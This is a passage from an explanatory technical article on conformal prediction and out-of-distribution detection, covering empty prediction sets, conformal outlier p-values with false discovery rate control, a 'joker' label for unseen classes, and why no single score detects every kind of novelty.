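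Outlier exposure made by far the largest contribution, but the 82.4% figure comes from detectors that had usually trained on other spectra of the same class as the one being tested. Sasli and colleagues divided the 289 spectra into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four, so a detector tested on some novae had trained on others. Even the combination that detected 34.3% needed example outliers, because its decision trees had to be trained to recognise them. Without such examples, the best result was 29.8%, from distance scores.

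The experiment provides little evidence about how the detector handles a class that nobody has seen before. Only two of the excluded classes had a single spectrum, which ensured that no other member appeared in training. The detector caught one, a long gamma-ray burst, and missed the other, a type of active galaxy called a BL Lac object, but two spectra are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Detection also varied among the larger classes. The detector caught 16 of 17 gamma-ray burst afterglows and 54 of 67 spectra in the main nova group, but only 5 of 11 blazars and 4 of 10 calcium-rich transients. The calcium-rich spectra are almost indistinguishable from those of one known kind of supernova.

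### A blazar that looked familiar

A blazar is an active galaxy with a jet pointing towards Earth. Its spectrum can be smooth and blue, like that of the hot gas around a cataclysmic variable. ASTRANet labelled the blazar AT 2024uln a cataclysmic variable with a probability of 92.7%. The six networks gave similar probabilities, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. At α = 0.05, the prediction set contained only that wrong label.

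A density-based set might not have been empty either, because the spectrum looked like an ordinary cataclysmic variable when judged by its features' distance from the centre of that class. That distance was 0.87 times the radius that contains 95% of the class's training examples.

The combined anomaly score did flag the blazar, with a p-value of 0.046. Sasli and colleagues computed the p-value by comparing the blazar's score with those of familiar spectra that had also been labeled cataclysmic variables. There were only about 60 of these, so roughly two looked at least as anomalous as the blazar. If one or two more had, the blazar would not have been flagged at α = 0.05.

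Confidence is still the better signal for ordinary mistakes. Among familiar test spectra, the classifier's highest probability separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the anomaly score. Sasli and colleagues recommend flagging a spectrum if its anomaly score is high, sending it to a person if the score is low but the classifier is unsure, and accepting the label otherwise. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest from 86.6% to 91.2%. Of the spectra set aside, 72% had anomaly scores below the alarm threshold, so the two checks mostly picked out different spectra.

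### Where the false alarms fall

At α = 0.05, the calibrated anomaly score flagged about 5% of familiar spectra. Sasli and colleagues divided these spectra into fifths by anomaly score and found a false-alarm rate of about 25% in the highest fifth and zero in the other four. This is almost unavoidable, because the detector flags only the highest scores, and 5% of all the spectra is a quarter of one fifth. The false alarms from empty sets likewise all fall on the familiar inputs with the lowest credibility. An astronomer who reviews only strange-looking spectra will therefore see a false-alarm rate much higher than α.

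To even out the rate, Sasli and colleagues calibrated separately within each fifth and each predicted class, which brought coverage to about 95% in every fifth. But this version flags a spectrum when the classifier's confidence is low compared with its confidence on equally anomalous familiar spectra. A high anomaly score alone no longer triggers a flag, so a confident error like the blazar's could pass. Because the rate is even, this version also flags about 5% of the most ordinary-looking spectra.

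The reported detection rates for the calibrated anomaly score are hard to interpret. At α = 0.025, one table gives an overall rate of 38%, but the rates by predicted class in another table imply an overall rate of about 96%. The figures of 34.3% and 82.4% come from a separate test and don't depend on either table.

The blazar's p-value of 0.046 describes how unusual it looked among familiar spectra with the same label. Sasli and colleagues also present one minus the p-value, incorrectly, as the probability that a label is wrong. For familiar spectra, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one minus the p-value averages about 50%, while the classifier is wrong only 13.4% of the time.

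The calibration can fail when the distribution changes, because it compares new scores with old ones. Suppose an observatory installs a noisier spectrograph and the anomaly scores of ordinary supernovae rise. The threshold still comes from the old spectra, so the detector flags more than 5% of spectra from familiar classes. If every new score exceeded every old one, the detector would flag every spectrum at α = 0.05, provided each group had enough calibration examples for an alarm to be possible. To restore the intended false-alarm rate, astronomers need spectra from the new instrument that they know belong to familiar classes.

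## Testing directly for an outlier or a new class

A prediction set comes from K tests, one for each class, of whether the input could belong to that class. A user who only wants to know whether a scan is unfamiliar can instead run a single test of whether it comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

### One test for the whole distribution

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this test. It needs one score per input, s(x), such as the distance to the nearest training scan, and it needs no labels. With a higher score meaning a stranger input, the p-value is

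p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 19 calibration scans, one with a distance of 8 and the other 18 with distances below 7. A new scan with a distance of 7 has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10, so the test flags it at α = 0.10. The false-alarm rate is at most α, by the same ranking argument as for prediction sets. The score can come from any detector in the previous section, including energy, which cannot be used to choose between labels.

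If both methods use the same underlying score and all classes share a threshold, the single test flags at least as many inputs as the empty-set rule. Credibility compares the new input's smallest score over all labels with the calibration examples' scores for their true labels, while the single test compares it with their smallest scores. An example's smallest score is never above the score for its true label, so the outlier p-value is never above credibility. In the study of cervical cells, LAC gave no empty sets at α = 10%. A single test using the largest class probability would have flagged about 10% of the familiar images, along with any OOD images whose largest class probability was as low. But both methods rank inputs in the same order, so a user could flag the same inputs with empty sets by raising α.

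Separate tests for each class are better than a single test when the proportions of the known classes change. Suppose 10% of the calibration scans show MS, and half of those look more unusual than almost any other scan from the known classes. At α = 5%, nearly all of the single test's false alarms are MS scans, and it flags half of all MS patients. In a clinic where half the patients have MS, its false-alarm rate would be 25%. Separate tests keep the rate at or below 5% for any mixture of the known classes.

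The single test would be safe for the clinic only if it flagged at most 5% of MS scans, which means lowering α to about 0.5%. It would then miss more outliers. In the earlier example with separate thresholds, a single cut-off of 10 units, wide enough to accept 95% of MS scans, would accept scan A, for which the class-wise tests rejected both labels.

*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) tests a change in class proportions on photographs. The 2,000 calibration images were 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, but each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, methods that pooled the classes could fall far short of their target coverage, while class-wise calibration reached it. However, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) reports that class-wise calibration gives larger sets when the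 proportions stay the same. BCOPS relies on an assumption that Han and colleagues call generalized label shift, and class-wise tests are the natural choice under that assumption.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 scans are OOD and α is 5%, a test will flag about 50 familiar scans. Even if it catches all ten outliers, about five out of six alarms will be false.

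A hospital that has to review every flagged scan may care more about the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a target q:

1. Compute the outlier p-value of each of the m inputs in the batch and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the r-th smallest with the limit rq/m.
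3. Find the largest r for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

At a cut-off of rq/m, there should be at most about rq false alarms among m inputs, which is a share q of the r inputs flagged. The table shows the six smallest p-values in a batch of ten scans, with 999 calibration scans and a target q of 10%. The other four p-values are 0.37, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.93.

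| Rank r | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.240 | 0.06 | no |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags four scans, including the third, even though it exceeded its own limit. A fixed cut-off of 0.10 would have flagged five.

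The FDR is at most q times the share of familiar inputs in the batch, so the procedure is stricter than necessary when outliers are common. Storey's correction estimates that share from the large p-values, which come mostly from familiar inputs. Three of the ten p-values are above 0.5, so the estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 × 0.5) = 0.8. The target becomes 0.10/0.8 = 0.125, which raises the fifth limit to 0.0625, so the procedure flags the fifth scan too.

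A rare outlier in a large batch is hard to flag because no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 10%, a lone outlier can pass the first limit only if the batch has at most 100 inputs, however strange the outlier is. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods with an accurate model of the data may do better when outliers are few but extreme.

### The effect of a shared calibration set

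All the p-values in a batch use the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration scans happen to be more typical than usual, every new scan looks stranger by comparison and all the p-values fall. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two familiar inputs is 1/(n + 2) for n calibration examples, or about 0.001 when n is 1,000. This correlation is small, but its effect can add up over a large batch.

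This breaks Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. When a batch of familiar inputs is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For the worst 10% of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, because it is valid under a form of positive dependence in which a higher p-value for one familiar input makes high p-values for the others more likely. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal outlier p-values have this property. They also prove that Storey's correction remains valid for these p-values, although it can fail for others with the same kind of dependence. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) relies on the dependence result to apply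 Benjamini–Hochberg directly.

The result assumes that familiar inputs in the batch have the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of detecting prompts meant to attack a language model. If the reference prompts come only from selected users, ordinary prompts from other users may look different, and the FDR limit no longer holds. Reweighting can restore it if the difference between the two groups is known.

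### A guarantee for one calibration set

The FDR is an average over possible batches and calibration sets, so the share of false alarms in one batch can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) seeks to bound that share. Bates and colleagues instead address the problem that a user usually has only one calibration set and may keep using it for years.

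The false-alarm rate depends on the calibration set in the same way as the miss rate of prediction sets, so the earlier Beta formula applies. With 100 calibration examples and α = 10%, roughly one calibration set in 20 gives a false-alarm rate above 15%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the observed rates matched it closely.

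Calibration-conditional p-values protect against an unlucky calibration set. The user chooses a tolerance δ. If δ is 10%, the method raises the p-values just enough that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is within its limit at every cut-off simultaneously. To find the increase, the method treats the calibration scores' true ranks in the population as n random numbers between 0 and 1. It computes upper limits b₁ to b_n such that, with probability 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is at most b_i for every i. It then replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with b_i.

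With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 10%, one version of this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. At a target FDR of 10%, the largest batch in which a lone outlier could pass the first limit then shrinks from 100 inputs to 21. But the adjusted p-values are independent once the calibration set is fixed, so even Fisher's test is safe for at least 90% of calibration sets.

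Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and adjusted p-values on real data with a target FDR of 20%. Outliers made up one tenth of each test set, and the score came from an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate an input from the rest. Each pair of figures gives the result for ordinary p-values first.

| Data | FDR at the 90th percentile of calibration runs | Outliers caught on average |
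|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle readings | 22.8%, 19.8% | 98.1%, 98.0% |
| Network intrusions | 23.0%, 16.8% | 75.4%, 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8%, 20.2% | 67.9%, 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6%, 17.3% | 41.7%, 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6%, 17.0% | 17.6%, 5.9% |

With ordinary p-values, the average FDR was close to the 20% target on all five datasets, but an unlucky user could have an FDR several percentage points higher. The adjustment eliminated most detections where outliers were subtle but almost none where they were obvious. On another dataset, which contained images of small objects, neither version detected any outliers because the score did not separate them from familiar images.

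Batches were easier to judge than single inputs. When Bates and colleagues tested whether batches of digits contained outliers, they identified 81% of the affected batches using the adjusted p-values, at a stricter FDR target of 10%. But flagging a batch does not show which of its members are outliers.

### Corrected benchmark figures

Random variation in the familiar sample also affects published comparisons of detectors. A benchmark estimates the false-alarm rate from a finite number of familiar test images, and any error in that estimate carries over to AUROC and FPR95. Novello and colleagues use the adjustment by Bates and colleagues to replace the estimated rate with an upper limit, then recompute the two measures as conformal AUROC and conformal FPR95.

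They applied this to 18 detectors in the OpenOOD benchmark, using ResNet-18 networks and a 99% guarantee. These are some of the results:

| Detector and OOD images | AUROC, before and after | FPR95, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, near CIFAR-10 | 0.877, 0.866 | 53.6%, 55.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, near CIFAR-10 | 0.907, 0.897 | 34.5%, 36.7% |
| Maximum softmax, near ImageNet-200 | 0.833, 0.819 | 55.3%, 57.7% |
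| Nearest neighbour, far from ImageNet-200 | 0.935, 0.923 | 26.5%, 29.7% |

AUROC typically fell by 0.01 to 0.02, and FPR95 rose by two or three percentage points. That loss is small for a detector with an AUROC above 0.9, but larger than many of the improvements of new detectors over old ones. The correction worsens most detectors' results by similar amounts, so it changes their ranking little and is mainly useful for judging how much to trust a figure.

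Corrections were larger on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets that often have far fewer test examples. On its hepatitis data, the correction lowered an isolation forest's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.54 at a 95% guarantee, so the forest's apparent success could have been mostly luck.

The corrected figures are cautious limits rather than better estimates, and they account only for chance variation in the familiar images. The detection rate still comes directly from the benchmark's OOD images, so the correction does not protect a hospital whose outliers are harder to detect than those in the benchmark.

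### A label for classes not yet seen

An input can belong to a new class without coming from a new distribution. A botanist who photographs plants in one forest will keep finding species that are missing from earlier photographs, because some species are rare. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It assumes that old and new examples are exchangeable but allows any number of possible labels, including infinitely many.

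An ordinary prediction set can contain only labels that have already appeared, so it misses every new one. If P(new) is the probability that the next label is new, Xie and colleagues prove that

1 − α − P(new) ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − P(new).

Coverage can fall below its target by as much as the probability of a new label. One example is the Dirichlet process, a standard model of data in which new categories keep appearing. After n examples, the next label is new with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ controls how often new labels appear. Otherwise it repeats an earlier label, with common labels more likely to recur. With θ = 100 and n = 100, the next label is new with probability 0.5, so coverage is between 0.4 and 0.5 when the target is 0.9.

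Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the list of possible labels, a single label that stands for every class not yet seen. They use two tests to decide when to use it, one for evidence that an input's label is not new and one for evidence that it is.

| Evidence found | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| The label is not new | ordinary set |
| The label is new | joker only |
| Neither, or both | ordinary set and joker |

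The allowed error α is divided into three parts, one for the ordinary set and one for each test. This division guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where the joker counts as correct if the label is new.

### Good–Turing p-values

The test for dropping the joker uses an idea by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of finding a new species from the number of species seen exactly once. If M₁ labels have appeared once among n examples, their estimate is M₁/n. The conformal version is

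p(new) = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

If the next label is new, it appears exactly once among all n + 1 examples, and so do the M₁ labels seen once before. Each of the n + 1 examples was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is among these M₁ + 1 examples is (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the botanist has 999 photographs, and 80 species appear exactly once. The p-value is 81/1,000, or 0.081. If the part of α allotted to this test is 0.05, the p-value exceeds it, so the prediction set must include the joker. This is true for every new photograph, because the calculation ignores what the photograph shows.

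A second version uses the image. It scores how closely each photograph resembles those of species seen at least twice, and counts only the once-seen species whose photographs score at least as high as the new one. If 20 of the 80 do, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021, and the joker can be dropped because the new photograph looks so much like the common species that it probably doesn't show a new species.

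This test limits the share of all inputs that have a new label but no joker in their prediction set. It does not guarantee catching any particular share of the new labels. If only 2% of plants belong to new species and the limit is 5%, the method could omit the joker for every one of those plants and still meet its guarantee.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from a Dirichlet process, with 2,000 labelled examples, θ from 0 to 1,000 and a coverage target of 90%. They averaged results over 50 repetitions with 1,000 test examples each. As new labels became more common, the coverage of ordinary sets fell below the target, while sets with the joker met it throughout. At θ = 1,000, a third of new examples have new labels, so ordinary sets cannot cover more than 67%. Sets needed the joker least often with the image-based kind of p-value, applied here to three simulated features.

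Another experiment used photographs of 2,000 people from CelebA, with between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled images and a coverage target of 80%. Ordinary prediction sets missed the target when there were few labelled images, because many test faces then belonged to people not yet seen. Sets with the joker met the target at every sample size. Putting the rare labels into the training data instead of the calibration set, and reweighting to correct for this, made the sets considerably smaller.

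Dividing α makes the sets larger than necessary when no new labels occur. Xie and colleagues use the data to choose how to divide α, which worked in their experiments, but their proof does not cover it.

### Two kinds of newness

In an outlier test, an input is new if it comes from another distribution. Xie and colleagues call a label new if it comes from the same population but has not appeared yet. In a face recognition system, a person photographed for the first time is new only in the second sense, so an outlier test that flagged the photograph would be raising a false alarm by its own definition, even if the user found the warning useful. A photograph of a dog is new in the first sense, and the joker's guarantee does not cover it.

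The same scan can fall into either category, depending on how the hospital collected its data. If the calibration set is a random sample of all patients and happens to include no stroke patients, the next stroke scan has a new label but comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. If the hospital deliberately left stroke patients out, the scan is out of distribution.

The three signals therefore tell a user different things:

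| Signal | Meaning | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No known label fits well enough | At most a share α of familiar inputs get one |
| Outlier flag | The input is among the strangest, whatever its label | At most a share α of familiar inputs get one |
| Joker | The label may be one not yet seen | The true label is new and the joker missing for at most the chosen share of inputs |

The joker stays in the prediction set unless there is evidence that the label is not new, whereas an empty set or an outlier flag requires evidence that something is unusual. A joker next to several ordinary labels is therefore a weak warning. Where new labels are common, many inputs with known labels will get a joker too.

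In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, a joker on its own did not depend on strong evidence from the image, even though it sounds like a much stronger result. Their test for rejecting all the known labels used only how often each label had appeared and a random number. The test can therefore show that new labels are common in the population, but not that this particular face is unlike the known ones.

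An outlier test and a prediction set can also disagree in useful ways. A scan of an Alzheimer's patient from a new scanner might get an outlier flag and the correct single label, so a radiologist would know to check the image without discarding the diagnosis. Xie and colleagues suggest combining their method with outlier detection, so that a system could decline to classify the dog and still offer the joker for the unknown person.

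## Does an empty set show that an input is novel?

Guan and Tibshirani interpret an empty set as a sign that the input is probably far from the training data. Sasli and colleagues go further and take it as a sign of a new class. The reasoning behind this stronger reading has four steps:

1. An empty set means that the input fits every known class poorly.
2. Familiar inputs rarely fit every known class poorly.
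3. Most inputs with empty sets are therefore unfamiliar.
4. An unfamiliar input belongs to a new class.

Each step can fail, even when the coverage guarantee holds.

### What a poor fit means

An empty set means that every label scored worse than its threshold. Whether the input fits the classes poorly depends on what the score measures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores from an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. Class probabilities reflect how hard it is to choose among the known labels, and distances reflect how unusual the network's features are, but neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

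Because LAC uses class probabilities, its set can be empty for an image that fits two classes well. A picture of a desk may fit "keyboard" and "mouse" equally well, so a network divides its probability between them, and both may be too low to enter the set. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about photographs with several objects than about other ImageNet images. When they used this uncertainty to separate such photographs from images of new classes, AUROC was only about 0.6.

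Distances have a different weakness, because a network may not learn features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. The task didn't require telling cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The main effect of this weakness is that new inputs get a label when their sets should be empty.

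Irrelevant features cause errors too. Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed OOD images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection of images made others harder to detect.

One reply is that detectors can use more than the logits. Logits are weighted sums of the network's features, so part of the feature vector may have no effect on them. *CORE* (2026) adds a score for this part, which could reveal a new class even when the logits look normal. But if the network never computed a difference between cats and dogs, for example, the score cannot recover it.

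Some reported failures come from faults in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, at flagging memos among scanned documents. Both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911.

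The corrected tests still support Li and colleagues' main point. Balachandran held out four document classes in turn. The best detector for each class scored between 0.86 and 0.94, while a linear classifier trained with examples of the new class scored between 0.96 and 0.99. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the linear classifier scored 0.88. The network's output contained much of the information needed to detect the new class, but familiar data alone were not enough to identify which part of it mattered.

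Larger networks lose less information. Even with the largest one that Li and colleagues tested, though, a linear classifier trained on the network's features for both familiar and OOD images fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult collection. This shortfall is better read as an upper estimate of what the features have lost than as "irreducible", the term Li and colleagues use, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

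The strongest reply is that some prediction sets do address the question that Li and colleagues want answered. BCOPS, the method that compares each known class with an unlabelled batch, estimates the ratios f_k(x)/f_test(x). In its model of the batch, these ratios determine the probability that an input is an outlier:

P(outlier | x) = 1 − Σ_k π̃_k f_k(x)/f_test(x),

where π̃_k is the share of class k in the batch. In the earlier example with 10% of the batch near 20, this probability is almost zero at x = 2 and almost one at x = 20. An empty BCOPS set therefore has a much closer connection to novelty than an empty LAC set.

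This works only for the kinds of outlier in the batch. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they added an "other" class to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines. After training with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", the network put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Groups with more false alarms

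The coverage guarantee limits empty sets to a share α of familiar inputs, but only on average across all of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. If 5% of patients are under 25, the guarantee allows this, and every patient under 25 could get an empty set. Within any group, the false-alarm rate (the share of familiar inputs that get empty sets) can be as high as α divided by the group's share of all familiar inputs. At α = 5%, a group that makes up a tenth of patients could have a false-alarm rate of 50%.

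Class-conditional calibration guarantees coverage for each diagnosis, but not for groups within a diagnosis. If young patients were at most 5% of MS patients, they could all get empty sets and the guarantee would still hold. A hospital that read those sets as signs of a new disease would repeatedly make that mistake with young MS patients.

No method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues explain that if the features are continuous, the calibration data will practically never contain another patient with exactly the same values, so the data can't rule out that this patient is an exception. For numerical outcomes, such as a change in blood pressure, a method with this guarantee would need intervals of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later methods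 that improve coverage for particular kinds of input in practice but guarantee it only on average.

To keep the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, it is enough to run the ordinary method at the stricter error level αδ. A group's misses are then at most αδ of all inputs, and dividing by the group's share, which is at least δ, gives a miss rate of at most α. For α = 5% and groups of at least 10%, this error level is 0.5%.

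Lowering α also lowers the detection rate. In the earlier example with two normal classes centred at −2 and 2, suppose a new class is centred at 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Density-based sets would be empty for more than 99% of its members at α = 5%, but for only about 6% at α = 0.5%. A remote input at x = 20 would still get an empty set. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this simple approach of lowering α if the groups can be of any kind.

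Hospitals rarely need protection for every possible group. They can choose the ones that matter, such as age bands, and calibrate separately for each or at least check each group's false-alarm rate. Barber and colleagues also adapt split conformal prediction to protect groups of similar patients rather than arbitrary collections of people. More complex collections of groups require wider prediction intervals.

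Even a coverage guarantee for every large group would not make empty sets informative. Barber and colleagues describe a method that takes sets with very high coverage and replaces some with empty ones at random, regardless of the patient. If the original coverage is 99.75%, the method can empty about 2.6% of the sets and still keep 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients.

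### How many empty sets are novel

The third step depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 scans show a new disease, and that the prediction set is empty for 60% of these scans and 5% of the familiar ones. Then 60 novel scans and 495 familiar ones get empty sets, so only about 11% of the empty sets come from novel scans.

If π is the share of novel inputs, Bayes' rule gives

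P(novel | empty) = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

The next table applies this formula to the example above and to three earlier experiments, with different shares of novel inputs. For ASTRANet, the false-alarm rate is a range derived from the error budget. For the intrusion data, it is the highest rate consistent with the reported coverage.

| Example | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Novel, if π = 0.1% | Novel, if π = 1% | Novel, if π = 10% |
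|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scans | 60% | 5% | 1% | 11% | 57% |
| ASTRANet, α = 0.20 | 40% | 6.6–20% | 0.2–0.6% | 2–6% | 18–40% |
| Evidence-based score, clothing among digits | 24% | 0.23% | 9% | 51% | 92% |
| BCOPS, network intrusions | 97.3% | 0.06% | 62% | 94% | 99% |

An empty set from the digit classifier is much stronger evidence of novelty than one from the hypothetical scan classifier, even though the digit classifier's detection rate is less than half as high. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. If a fraction π of inputs is novel, an input with an empty set is more likely to be novel than not only if this ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, which is 99 when 1% of inputs are novel. The scan classifier's ratio is 12. For the intrusion data it is about 1,600, which is why about 98% of the connections with empty sets were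 new attacks, although new attacks made up only 3.5% of all connections.

An alarm can still be useful when it is usually wrong. A radiologist who reviewed all 555 scans with empty sets would find 60 cases of the new disease, or about one case per nine scans. Reviewing scans at random would find one case per 100 scans. Whether nine reviews per case is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case would do.

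Lowering α can also raise the share of empty sets that come from novel inputs, if the false-alarm rate falls by a larger factor than the detection rate. If false alarms fell from 5% to 0.5% and detection fell from 60% to 40%, about 45% of the empty sets would come from novel inputs. This is more likely to work when the new class is far from the known ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs from known classes

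An unfamiliar input can still belong to a known class, as the new scanner example showed. Blur from a patient's movement or a rare form of a known disease can also make every label fit poorly, even though the correct one is on the list.

Suppose the 10,000 scans include 100 with the new disease and 200 that are blurred, and that half of the blurred scans get empty sets. If the other scans get empty sets at the same rates as before, there are 60 empty sets from the new disease, 100 from blur and 485 from familiar scans. About 25% of the empty sets come from out-of-distribution scans, but only 9% come from scans that belong to a new class.

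The size of a detector's score is a poor guide to why an input is unfamiliar. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) trained models on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on altered images of the same classes and on images of butterflies and handwritten digits. Several detectors separated most of these collections from the familiar images. Flipped images and images altered to fool a classifier tended to score closer to the familiar ones than butterflies and digits did. But the scores overlapped so much that neither clustering nor a trained network could reliably use them to tell the kinds of unfamiliar image apart.

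The team's own method, DISC, uses several measurements. It adds different levels of noise to an image, has a diffusion model trained on familiar data remove the noise, and compares each result with the original. One measurement compares the structure of the two images, and another compares the features a neural network extracts from them. Together they can distinguish kinds of change that a single score mixes up. DISC matched or outperformed leading detectors and also identified the type of OOD input. An empty set could prompt such a test, but it contains too little information to replace it.

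Whether a class is new also depends on how people choose the labels. Sasli and colleagues merged at least 23 subtypes of astronomical event into seven classes. They kept 478 spectra of peculiar exploding stars within one common class so that the anomaly detector would not treat these known subtypes as discoveries. With different labels, the novae they left out of training could have been rare members of a known class.

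Some users don't need to know why a scan is unfamiliar, because any unfamiliar scan should go to a person. But the hospital needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. It should repeat a blurred scan, recalibrate after a change of scanner, and add a label for a new disease. Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs can also make it worse at recognizing known classes when their appearance changes. When Li and colleagues used outlier exposure, the network's accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than ten percentage points.

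### Novel inputs that get a label

Inferring that an input is familiar because its prediction set is nonempty is often correct, but mainly because novel inputs are rare. In the first scan example, 40 of the 9,445 scans with nonempty sets show the new disease, or about 0.4%, compared with 1% of all scans. If 10% of all scans showed the new disease, about 4.5% of those with nonempty sets would show it.

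The label itself may be no evidence of whether an input is novel. Suppose dogs and cats have exactly the same distribution of features, as they nearly did in Li and colleagues' three-class network. The p-value for "cat" then has the same distribution for both animals, so about 95% of dogs get the label "cat" at α = 5% and about 80% do at α = 20%, just like real cats. Changing α or adding calibration data can't make an empty set more likely for a dog than for a cat. ASTRANet's blazars came close to this case, since the classifier put ten of the 11 in the same wrong class, with an average confidence of 79%.

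Language models can show the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold on the model's uncertainty that flagged 5% of familiar examples flagged fewer than 5% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have labeled many of its examples correctly. Missing a change of distribution is only harmful if the label is wrong or the user needed to know about the change.

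The best reply is that two classes overlap in a particular network's features, not in the images, so a network that has learned to recognise many animals can easily separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally improves detection. But the improvement is slow for classes that closely resemble the known ones, and a user cannot check for any improvement on a class nobody has thought of.

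### Why no test detects everything

Any single score has blind spots if different inputs can get the same score, as in the dog example. Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier proof of this. Suppose that half of the familiar Alzheimer's scans show more shrinkage on the left side of the brain and half on the right, and that the score treats both sides alike. A new group of patients who all have more shrinkage on the right would produce the same distribution of scores. A test based on that score would flag them at the false-alarm rate, however many scans were used to calibrate it.

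In this example, every scan in the new group resembles some familiar scan, but the same thing can happen with entirely different images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports two cases in which models that estimate the likelihood of images gave almost identical distributions of scores to familiar and OOD images. One model was trained on clothing and tested on letters, and the other was trained on celebrity faces and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles.

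Another score might catch those images, but the best score for one kind of outlier can perform terribly on another. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the AUROC of two rankings for this example and for an added case where the OOD inputs are centred at −2.

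| Most suspicious inputs | OOD centred at 2 | OOD centred at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest familiar density | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Highest value | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Ranking inputs by value is the best possible test for outliers centred at 2, even though it ignores how common each input is among the familiar ones. But a user has to know which side the outliers will be on to choose this test.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) partly solves this by running several conformal tests with different scores and combining the results. The combination performed more evenly across kinds of OOD input than single scores did and still limited false alarms. But using more tests requires a stricter threshold for each. The simplest way to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% with five tests is to run each at 1%, so an outlier that only one score can detect has to be more extreme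 to be flagged.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its type of classifier can achieve, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration. An error can be a wrong label for a familiar input, a false alarm or a missed outlier.

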